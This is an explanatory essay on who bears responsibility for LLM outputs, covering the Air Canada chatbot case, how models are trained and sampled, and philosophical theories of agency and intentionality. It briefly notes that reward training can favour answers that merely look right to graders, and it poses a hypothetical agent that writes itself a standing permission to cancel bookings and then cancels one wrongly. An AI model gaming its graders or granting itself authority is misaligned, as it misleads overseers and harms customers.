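# Agency, intention and responsibility for what language models do

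## How a model's output comes about and what responsibility requires

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its makers train first to continue text and then to work as an assistant or an agent. Companies use LLMs to answer customers, write software and handle correspondence. Some of their output does harm, for example when someone relies on a false statement or a command deletes the wrong files. Deciding who is responsible draws on philosophy (what it takes to act, or to mean something), computer science and law.

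A small dispute about plane tickets illustrates most of the difficulty. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver at the airline's reduced bereavement rate. According to a chatbot on the site, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page of the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the full fare, applied for the refund within a week, and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt did not receive the refund.

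Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest, in his words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the submission remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot is part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, the information was false, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on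 it and lost money. Rivers ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

The failed defence mixes four questions. Did anything act, apart from the people at Air Canada? Did anything mean what the chatbot's sentence seemed to mean, or produce it for a purpose? What caused the sentence to be wrong? And who has to answer for it? Rivers could settle the last question largely without answering the other three. As the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) noted, it appears that nobody presented evidence about what the chatbot was or who had designed or programmed it, so the decision leaves open whether it ran on an LLM. That hardly matters for a refund of a few hundred dollars, but it matters more when the harm is serious or when several companies contributed to the system and each blames the others.

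### From training text to a sentence on the screen

Three parties make the decisions that shape an LLM's output. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the model in a product or service, or runs it as an agent. The user sends requests to the deployed system. One company can fill two of these roles. For example, OpenAI trained the model GPT-5 and also runs ChatGPT, the product built around it. Often the roles fall to different companies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a customer service chatbot that one company designs and another company's AI powers. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages of the training.

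The first stage is pretraining. The developer collects a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filters out duplicates and some of the harmful material. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output) to lower the penalty, and repeats this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

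The developer decides what text goes in and how the training runs, but nobody decides what the network learns from any given page or writes the rules it will follow. The people who wrote the pages mostly did so for purposes other than training a model.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is not yet much use for answering an airline's customers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues a text where a user would want a reply. Given a customer's question, it might well produce three more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers fix this with post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. In this step, people or other models write examples of instructions with good responses, and developers train the network to imitate them.

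The model is then trained with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare alternative answers and mark the better one. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the next steps. A second network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the human judgement with a program that checks whether the answer matches a known solution or the code passes its tests.

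Decisions are spread among more parties here than in pretraining. The developer writes the guidelines, but annotators apply them, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow population of annotators among the standard method's limits. Whoever writes a checking program decides what counts as success. Sometimes the judge is a language model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report by an open model's developers, describes a reinforcement learning stage with roughly 100,000 prompts, in which some rewards came from checkable answers and others from a language model's verdict. In all of these variants the reward depends on what the judge or the program can detect, so an answer that only looks right to a hurried annotator earns the same reward as one that is right.

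After training, the deployer builds a system around the model. The most direct way to shape the model's output at this stage is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's messages. An airline might instruct the assistant to be brief and polite, and to answer questions about fares only from the policy pages included in the prompt. The system prompt adds text to the start of the input without changing the model's weights. Post-training has made outputs that follow such instructions more likely, so the prompt works most of the time. The deployer also chooses which documents and tools to connect, whether to add a filter that blocks certain outputs, and how much to test the system before customers use it. If the airline includes an outdated policy page, the model can follow its instructions perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

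The user's message goes in next, after the system prompt, and the user decides how to word it and what to leave out. The model now has one long text in front of it and produces the reply a token at a time. For each possible next token the network computes a score. Software converts the scores to probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the lengthened text. The usual conversion gives token *i*, with score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the probability

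exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) ÷ (the sum of exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*) over all tokens *j*),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose an airline's assistant has written "You can request the reduced fare", and only three tokens could come next: "before" with a score of 2, "within" with 1 and "after" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Roughly one customer in eleven gets "after", and since every later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of that reply will probably describe a refund after travel, fluently and with no sign of doubt. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "after" falls to 1.6 per cent. Software can also take the top-scoring token every time, which removes this source of variation, but if that token is wrong, every customer who sends the same message gets the wrong answer. The developer or deployer sets the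 temperature, but nobody chooses the individual tokens.

The same loop produces a reasoning model's "chain of thought", the intermediate text it generates before its answer. It also produces the outputs of LLM agents. An agent is an LLM connected to tools and run repeatedly. The surrounding software treats some of its outputs as commands, carries them out (sending an email, editing a file, buying something), and feeds the results back in as text. The text of a web page that an agent opens therefore becomes part of the model's input, and the page's author may be unknown to the developer, the deployer and the user.

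### Four things that "responsible" can mean

When so many contributions go into one sentence, the ambiguity of "who is responsible?" causes trouble. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the question's meanings with a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. Karin Boxer examines the story in her chapter of *Hart on Responsibility*, edited by Pulman. Four senses of responsibility matter for LLMs, and the captain's story illustrates all of them.

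- **Causal responsibility** belongs to whatever helped to bring an outcome about, whether or not it was a person. The captain insists that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss of the ship, and storms can be responsible in this sense.
- **Moral responsibility** makes someone a proper target of blame or praise. The captain, who got drunk every night of the voyage, is to blame for the deaths of his passengers, and no storm is to blame for anything.
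- **Accountability** is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others who can impose consequences, which is close to the definition that Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. A surviving captain would have to tell a board of inquiry why he was drunk on duty, and the board could take away his licence.
- **Liability** is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. A civil court can order the captain to pay for the lost cargo.

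Hart also spoke of role-responsibility, meaning the duties that come with a position. The captain, for example, was responsible for his passengers' safety before anything went wrong. Deployers and developers have duties of this kind, and people often blame them afterwards for failing to carry out those duties.

These kinds of responsibility do not always occur together. Under strict liability, a court can make someone pay who was not at fault. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel grants that this may have legal uses but finds it irrational as a moral position. In Moffatt's case, the chatbot's answer was causally responsible for the purchase, and Air Canada was liable for the loss. The tribunal named no individual as blameworthy. There was also rather little accountability, because the case ended without the airline telling the tribunal what its chatbot was or how the wrong answer had come about.

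### Control and knowledge

Moral responsibility is the most demanding of the four. Philosophers usually acknowledge two conditions for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over what happened, and the knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds this pair at the core of Hart's work on punishment and traces it back at least to Aristotle. Some accounts list three conditions. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), another entry in the Stanford encyclopedia, separates a causal connection to the outcome from the freedom to act otherwise, though both can be counted as part of the control condition.

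Nagel's example of a truck driver who runs over a child illustrates these conditions. The child has dashed into the road. Suppose also that the driver steps on the brake pedal and the brakes fail. The driver then meets neither condition, being unable to stop the truck and having had no idea that it would not stop. If a competent mechanic passed the brakes the day before and the defect was invisible, the driver is not to blame. Nagel observes that the driver will feel terrible but has no cause for self-reproach.

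Now suppose the driver had not had the brakes checked for a long time. The facts at the moment of the accident are the same, but most people would now blame the driver, because they also consider what the driver did earlier. The driver could have booked an inspection last month (control) and should have known that neglected brakes may fail (knowledge). Responsibility for failing to check the brakes then extends to the death. Nagel himself was interested in the role of luck. An equally careless driver would have only the missed inspection to regret if no child happened to run in front of the car.

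Looking further back also answers most pleas of ignorance. The entry on the epistemic condition gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill and throws Mary to the floor, breaking her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. He loses it if he ignored a sign above the button warning about the treadmill, because on the usual view ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is at fault for being ignorant. A few philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, argue that the person is not to blame unless the history behind the act includes something they knew was wrong when they did it. Most philosophers reject that requirement, and blaming someone because they "should have known" depends on this majority being right. They reject it largely because it would excuse so many ordinary wrongdoers, although they disagree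 about which step of the argument fails.

Philosophers also disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it, and the answer matters to anyone who deploys an LLM. On the stricter view, John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that pressing the button might break Mary's arm. On the looser view, it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. An airline whose assistant misstates its bereavement policy to a customer is in a similar position. Nobody at the company could have predicted that particular error before launch, so on the stricter view there may be nobody to blame. Philosophers call this kind of case a responsibility gap, which *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) describes as a mismatch between the responsibility we intuitively think someone should bear and the amount that anyone can properly bear. On the looser view, the airline's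 managers have a much weaker excuse, because anyone who knows that the system draws its words from a probability distribution can foresee that some of its answers about fares will be wrong, and can check the ones that cost customers money.

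## Agency: what would make a language model an agent

Air Canada's defence could only have worked if the chatbot had acted on its own. Agency is the capacity to act, not just to have effects. A storm that sinks a ship has effects, but only the ship's captain acts. Software companies call LLMs with tools "agents", but the name isn't evidence that they can act, since a manufacturer could also call a thermostat an agent.

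Whether a language model is an agent affects how we can describe what the people around it did. In work from the 1960s and 1970s, collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), the American philosopher Donald Davidson discusses what Joel Feinberg named the accordion effect. A man moves his finger, which flicks a switch, turns on a light and alerts a prowler. Once he has moved his finger, he has also done the rest, because "an agent causes what his actions cause". The description changes when there is another agent in the chain. If Jones gets Smith to deliberately shoot Clifford, Jones may have caused the death, but nobody would say that Jones shot Clifford. Suppose an airline connects an LLM to its booking system, and the LLM cancels a passenger's ticket by mistake. If the LLM is not an agent, the airline cancelled the ticket in the way the man alerted the prowler. If it is an agent,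 the airline's position is a little more like that of Jones, who may still be very much to blame.

The four test cases here are a thermostat, a base model that only continues text, a chat assistant that answers an airline's customers, and an LLM agent that the same airline allows to look up and cancel bookings, pay refunds and send emails.

### Acting for a reason

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, the standard conception explains action in terms of intention, and the standard theory explains intention in terms of causation by the agent's mental states. Elizabeth Anscombe supplied much of the conception but rejected the causal theory. Her *Intention* (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In the passage that opens O'Brien's *Actions and questions*, this is the sense in which a positive answer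 gives a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully reply, "I did not know I was doing that."

A person can know what they are doing under one description and not under another. In Anscombe's example, a man pumps water into the cistern of a house after someone has poisoned the source. He is moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the cistern and poisoning the people who live there. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is intentionally refilling the cistern but not intentionally poisoning anyone. *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching page from God and the Good Life, connects this with responsibility. Before we hold the man responsible for the poisoning, we have to ask whether he knew, or should have known, that he was poisoning people.

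Davidson used the same idea to define agency. A person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description. Someone who empties a cup on purpose, thinking that it holds tea, is the agent of spilling the coffee that was actually in it. They are not the agent of the spill if somebody else jiggles their hand. Mistakes are therefore actions, because someone who misreads a sign is intentionally reading it. This matters for LLMs because much of the harm they do looks like error. If answering the customer's question was an action, giving the wrong answer was one too.

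For Davidson, doing something intentionally means doing it for a reason. A reason combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a "pro attitude") with the belief that this action is of that kind, and it must also cause the action. A man may want to lose weight, believe that exercise would help, and go running, yet run only because a friend asked him to. Davidson argued that the man's real reason is the one that caused him to run. Anscombe held that a motive is not a cause, and that calling an action intentional does not attribute an extra feature to it.

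For an LLM, it matters in practice who is right. If reasons are causes, someone has to find out which internal states produced the output. If the test is whether "Why?" has an answer, a chat assistant seems to pass easily, because it will generate a reason whenever a user asks for one. But it generates that reason like any other text, and would produce an equally plausible answer even if the reason had played no part in the original output. Anscombe asked whether even people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are.

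A thermostat has no attitudes or beliefs in Davidson's sense, so it does not act. A base model does not seem to act either. It may continue a letter with "I want my money back", but that desire belongs to the letter's imagined writer. The chat assistant and the LLM agent are harder to judge. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026) argues that they do not act for reasons, and that drawing each token at random varies the output without making the system its author. Keshet extends this view to reasoning models. When such a system generates several solutions and picks one, it selects by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising any of them as supported by better reasons.

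The argument about sampling is convincing. The draw that gave one customer in eleven the word "after" resembles the jiggled hand much more than a choice. But a deployer can switch the randomness off, so the case against agency has to rest on the claim that statistical selection excludes reasons, which is less convincing. Davidson held that one event can have both a physical and a psychological description. A neuroscientist's account of someone's brain does not show that the person had no reasons, and an account of how a network computes probabilities does not by itself show that the network has none. Keshet needs the further premise that a model's internal states are about something only because people interpret them that way, which is a claim about intentionality. *Transforming Agency* (2024) denies that LLMs are agents but grants that they are difficult to exclude if thinking consists of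 drawing inferences from representations of the world. An LLM can, for example, get from a forecast of rain to the advice to take an umbrella.

### Having norms of one's own

A bacterium has no reasons in this sense, but biologists find it natural to say that it does things. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) looked for what such simple cases share with more complicated ones. They began with a description they expected nobody to dispute, "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms", and drew three conditions from it.

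- **Individuality:** the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A cell does this by continually producing its own parts and membrane. The pen, lamp and computer on a desk form a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system must be the active source of what happens between it and its environment. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting.
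- **Normativity:** the system must regulate what it does by a norm that comes from its own organisation. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body but serve no such norm, so they are not actions.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three. Asymmetry is the hardest to pin down, because a gliding bird acts even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Barandiaran and colleagues express it like this:

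d*S*/d*t* = *F<sub>Q</sub>*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G<sub>Q</sub>*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H<sub>T</sub>*(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for *S* and *E* have the same form, so the system and environment have symmetric roles. The equation for *p* breaks this symmetry because, for some period *T*, the system itself changes some of the conditions. For example, a diver and a person who slips off a cliff fall in almost the same way, but the diver used their muscles a moment earlier to go from standing on solid ground to falling freely.

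A thermostat fails the conditions for agency because its owner chooses the temperature and its manufacturer made it one object. *Transforming Agency* argues that ChatGPT fails them too, because people and their equipment keep it in existence, its training objective comes from outside the system, and it produces output only in response to a prompt. Memory, planning and tools help with the asymmetry condition, because the system's earlier outputs then shape its later inputs. But they do not give it an identity it maintains or norms it generates, so an LLM agent still fails.

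Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI system whose agency is harder to dismiss. It finds ways to earn money, pays for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. Barandiaran and colleagues do not require an agent to be alive. Their full definition requires a network of processes that enable one another, each of which would run down without the rest. An agent must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain the network. The imagined system's earnings pay for the servers, the servers run the model, and the model brings in the earnings. This meets much of the definition, though not obviously all of it, because the model's weights would survive on a disk if the earnings stopped, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart.

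Self-maintenance may be a good way to tell living activity from machinery, but it is of little use for deciding whom to blame. Bacteria are agents on this account, and nobody blames them. It would also be odd if the airline's LLM agent became more answerable for a cancelled ticket because it had started paying for its own electricity.

### Prediction and adaptation

In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett considers anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way to be a genuine believer.

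This standard is generous. Dennett applies the strategy to people, chess computers, clams, and a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. But nobody needs the strategy for a thermostat, because it is just as easy to predict from its design. No one could work out from billions of weights what the airline's LLM agent will do with a bereaved passenger's email. An employee who assumes that the agent knows the refund policy and is trying to settle the case will predict quite well that it will look up the booking, check the date of travel, and try again if the search fails. The strategy also works for the chat assistant, but it fails in some cases where it would work for a person. For example, the assistant may give opposite answers to a customer who asks about refunds twice.

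When we predict a base model's output by asking what someone wants and believes, those wants and beliefs belong to the writer the text portrays, not to the model. If the text so far is half of a furious letter from a passenger to an airline, the best way to predict the rest is to ask what the passenger wants. The wants and beliefs change with the text, so if it is half of the airline's reply, the question becomes what the airline wants.

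Useful predictions can also come about by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Someone who assumed the rock was trying to stop the water would predict its behavior correctly, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) when its actions had different effects on the world.

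Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. An experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, which swaps the two figures, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. If the mouse starts going left, its policy depends on what its actions lead to. Kenton and colleagues generalize this test by giving every variable in a causal model a companion variable that represents the rule governing it. They change these rules one at a time and record which other rules change in response. The variables whose rules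 respond are decisions.

The thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone converted the heater into a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for systems trained with rewards, where the training process adapts but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not. If the test were applied strictly to LLMs, the developer's training process would be an agent and the trained model would not.

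But an LLM can respond to new information in its prompt. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are easy to test because one can tell them that their actions will now have different consequences. The airline can do the same with its LLM agent by adding a line to the system prompt saying that, because of a fault, the refund command now charges the customer's card. If the agent stops using the command and emails a member of staff instead, its behaviour has adapted although its weights have not changed. Its policy is also unchanged if "policy" means the function from all possible input texts to outputs, but not if it means the way this agent handles refunds. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of relativity, since their procedure can classify the same variable differently depending on which other variables the modeller includes.

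An LLM agent may discover the fault by itself if the payment system's reply shows a charge, whereas a chat assistant depends on someone telling it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases what it calls functional agency on this causal definition, and requires that the system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. It treats functional agency as different from human agency, although the two share important features.

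| | Acts for reasons | Has norms of its own | Predictable from beliefs and wants | Adapts if its actions have new effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes, but there is no need | Only together with its designers |
| Model that only continues text | Probably not | No | Only the writers it portrays | Only together with its training |
| Chat assistant | Disputed | No | Mostly | Often, if someone tells it |
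| LLM agent with tools | Disputed | No | Mostly, over a wider range | Often, if it is told or can observe the change |

Tools make the most difference in the two columns on the right, which concern behaviour. They do not change where a system's norms come from or show whether its internal states are beliefs. Anyone assessing how dangerous a system might be has good reason to care most about adaptation, because a system that finds another route when one is blocked is harder to contain. Blame depends more on the disputed column, because the control and knowledge conditions apply to someone who can take account of reasons, and a system could adapt very well without meeting them.

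### Which thing would be the agent

Even if there is an agent in the airline's computers, it is hard to identify. *Transforming Agency* raises this problem for ChatGPT, where "the system" could mean the input as the network transforms it, the operations that transform it, or the hardware that runs them. For questions of blame, the four main candidates are the weights, one running copy, the character the model plays, and the whole system with its tools and memory.

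By "the model", people usually mean the weights, which a developer releases under a name and version number. The weights do nothing unless a computer runs them. While in use, they may produce thousands of unrelated replies at once, some of which contradict each other.

A running copy is closer to something that acts, since it handles one customer's case from beginning to end. But it is not a particular machine, since the deployer can process one message on one server and the next on another. The customer will not notice, because the text of the conversation lasts from message to message and contains everything needed to carry on.

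The third candidate comes from the role-play account that Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds set out in *Role play with large language models* (2023). A model trained on a wide range of human writing can continue a text in the manner of many different characters. Shanahan and his colleagues suggest that when a chat assistant replies, the model is playing one of these characters, and the prompt and the conversation so far determine which ones still fit. Usually several do, so they also describe the model as maintaining a set of possible characters that shrinks as the conversation goes on.

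They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The assistant says it has thought of an object, and the user asks questions about it and finally gives up. A person would now name the object they had in mind all along. But if the user has the system generate its last answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because no object was fixed at the start. *Transforming Agency* suggests a similar test in which readers ask GPT to keep a number secret. The result is less certain with reasoning models, which can write down an object in their chain of thought before the first question. As long as the software keeps that passage in the input, the model can base its later answers on that object.

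The role-play account explains how an assistant can be polite to one customer and menacing to another without any change to its weights. It also discourages people from taking a bizarre conversation as a glimpse of the model's true self, since Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is an authentic voice behind the parts. But the comparison with an actor fails when it comes to responsibility. An actor who plays a swindler isn't swindling anyone, and is a person who can be held to account for what happens in the performance. With an LLM, there may be no such person behind the part, and the harm can be real. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who has sent money to a real bank account will take little comfort in learning that the system was only playing a role. The people one can find are the developer, who makes one helpful character far more probable through post-training, and the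 deployer, who adjusts that character in the system prompt.

Leibo and colleagues choose the fourth candidate. They are interested in agents that run for a long time, remember past interactions and adapt their behaviour, and not in the underlying models. Their reason is practical, since they think something needs an "address" if people are to assign obligations to it. An address is a stable way for others to identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. A person has a name and a body, a company has an entry in a register, and an AI agent could have a registration or a cryptographic identity. They do not claim to have discovered what an AI system really is, and regard that question as unhelpful. Their argument is about where it would be useful to attach obligations, so it does not show that the whole system acts for reasons.

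### Many copies and switched models

These choices lead to different answers about blame. Suppose the airline's LLM agent wrongly cancels a ticket, and a hospital uses the same weights to arrange appointments. If the weights are the agent, the agent that cancelled the ticket also works at the hospital, yet it would be absurd to hold the hospital's system to account for the airline's ticket. The weights are still the right place to look when trying to prevent a repeat, because a tendency that comes from training can show up in every copy at both organisations, and the developer can retrain the weights.

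If the agent is the running copy, then that copy alone cancelled the ticket, but it stopped running when the case was closed. To ask the next morning why the ticket was cancelled, someone has to start a new copy and give it the log. The new copy will answer by interpreting the log, much as a new employee might explain a predecessor's decision. No one can question or penalize the original copy.

The whole system does last, but the deployer can replace its parts. Suppose that on Monday it runs on one developer's model and, while clearing up accidental double bookings, writes a note in its memory file that it may cancel duplicates without asking. On Tuesday the airline switches to a cheaper model from another developer and keeps the name, the tools, the system prompt and the memory. On Wednesday a father and son with the same name book seats on the same flight, and the system cancels one of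 the bookings.

The two developers' models each produced part of this mistake. The old model wrote the note, and the new one cancelled the seat because the note looked like a standing instruction, so each developer can blame the other. The airline put the system together, decided to carry the memory over, and could have read the file before the switch. It therefore had control over the combination that failed, whether or not the system counts as an agent. Establishing even this much would require a record of which model was running when the note was written and when the seat was cancelled.

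## Intentionality: whether a model's words are about anything

When a customer reads "You can request the reduced fare within 90 days", the sentence is about a fare. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. Beliefs, fears and maps have it, unlike storms and stones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the examples of a desire for chocolate and thoughts about Harry Potter, which show that a desire or thought can be about something that is absent or doesn't exist.

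Intentionality is the property of being about something, which is different from doing something intentionally. An intention to catch a flight is about the flight, but so is a fear of missing it, and people are rarely afraid on purpose. Whether a chatbot's sentence is about a fare is therefore a separate question from whether the chatbot produced it for a purpose.

### Original and derived intentionality

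The philosopher John Searle distinguished original intentionality, which a state has by itself, from derived intentionality, which something has because of how people interpret or use it. Keshet illustrates the difference by comparing a person with a thermometer. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none has made a mistake. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the figure means something only to the people who read it.

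In 1980 Searle asked his readers to imagine a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes that the rulebook prescribes, and passes them back. The answers look fluent to the people outside, but the person in the room understands none of them. Applied to LLMs, the argument goes like this:

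1. A computer program works on symbols by their form alone.
2. Working on the forms of symbols is not enough to understand them, as the person in the room shows.
3. An LLM is a program of this kind, since it only turns tokens into more tokens.
4. Training doesn't supply the missing understanding, because it connects tokens only with other tokens and not with the things they stand for.
5. The output is therefore not about anything for the model itself.
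6. People do read it as being about fares and flights, so this aboutness must come from the people who wrote the training text, built the system or read the answers.

The claim about training is a version of Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one string of characters to the next without finding out what any of them meant.

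A common reply to Searle is that the person is only one part of the room, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in their head, and still understand nothing. This answer isn't decisive, because someone who carries out billions of steps from memory need not be aware of what the steps achieve together. The claim about training is also harder to defend now that many models take in images and sound. Keshet answers that text still dominates in these systems, which often describe things that are not in the picture. But this objection is about how well current models use images, and it will weaken if they improve.

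Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue on different grounds for a stronger conclusion, that LLM output has no literal meaning because LLMs lack the intentions needed to give it one. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand her differently. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else in another language.

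The example shows that a speaker's intention can override what listeners think, but not that words mean nothing without such an intention. If a customer asks an airline's assistant whether a cricket bat can go in the cabin and it answers "Bats must go in the hold", nobody needs to look for an intention to know that "bats" means cricket bats.

### Meaning from causes and functions

Most people who use the name "Aristotle" never met the man. On causal theories of reference, they can still refer to him because their use of the name goes back through a chain of earlier speakers to people who knew him. An LLM learned the name from text written by people in that chain, so perhaps its output refers to Aristotle too. But Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, points out that on one version of the theory, each speaker has to intend to repeat the name they received, and that it is hard to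 see how an LLM could do that.

A name may refer to someone even if nobody intends it to at the time. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of automatic messages from a bank, in which "Samuel" refers to one customer in one message and another in the next. Nobody at the bank is thinking of either Samuel. The name refers because the bank and its customers share a practice in which such messages are about particular people. The meaning is therefore derivative, as Searle would expect, but the customer can still learn from the message that money has left the account.

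Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even an LLM's new sentences can inherit their meaning from human text, much as library books get theirs from the people who wrote them. This idea is harder to defend when an LLM uses a new name for a new thing. Suppose an airline's LLM agent notices a recurring fault in the booking records, calls it "the Tuesday ghost" and uses this name in its later reports. Nobody who wrote the training text used the name for that fault. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the reference would be easy to explain if the LLM had its own beliefs and intentions, which on some theories it could have without being conscious.

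According to functional theories, what an internal state is about depends on what the state does. A state is about rain if, for example, signs of rain cause it and it leads to conclusions about umbrellas. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein compare LLMs with several theories of representation. Some are based on a state's causes or the information it carries, some on whether the relations between states mirror the relations between things, as on a map, and some on what evolution or training has selected a state to track. They argue that LLMs meet important conditions of each theory, but they think the evidence that LLMs also have stable dispositions to act is inconclusive.

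Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a network may keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. They are responding to critics, who often object that an LLM only predicts the next word. Their reply is that what a process selects for doesn't determine how the result works. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans ended up keeping track of the truth about many things because it helped. This answers the objection but doesn't show that any particular model keeps track of what is true.

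### Belief as successful prediction

Dennett rejected Searle's distinction, arguing that human intentionality is derived too, since natural selection built human brains much as engineers build machines. Interpretationists build on his intentional stance. They count a system as a believer if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its actions well enough. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that this view attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if it can be interpreted, from its behaviour, as believing something, whether or not it really does.

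Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such predictions work. They collected 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf), and social science experiments whose results the model had to guess. They asked each model 16 questions about every case. Three were about how likely something was, and thirteen called for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. If a model acts as though it holds one belief about a patient, then a single number *z* between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

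log odds of "yes" = *α* + *β* × (log odds of *z*), with *β* greater than 0.

They estimated *α* and *β* for each question from other cases. Together these determine how high *z* must be before the model tends to answer "yes", and *β* determines how sharply its answers change around that point. If *α* is 2.08 and *β* is 3, for example, the model recommends the test 11 per cent of the time when *z* is one fifth, 50 per cent when *z* is one third, and 89 per cent when *z* is one half.

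Smolin and Wilder then estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, their predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Many of them also decided differently when the same choice was presented as a bet. For example, a model told to act when a probability is above one third should make the same decision when offered a bet that wins two points or loses one, because the bet is worth taking above the same probability.

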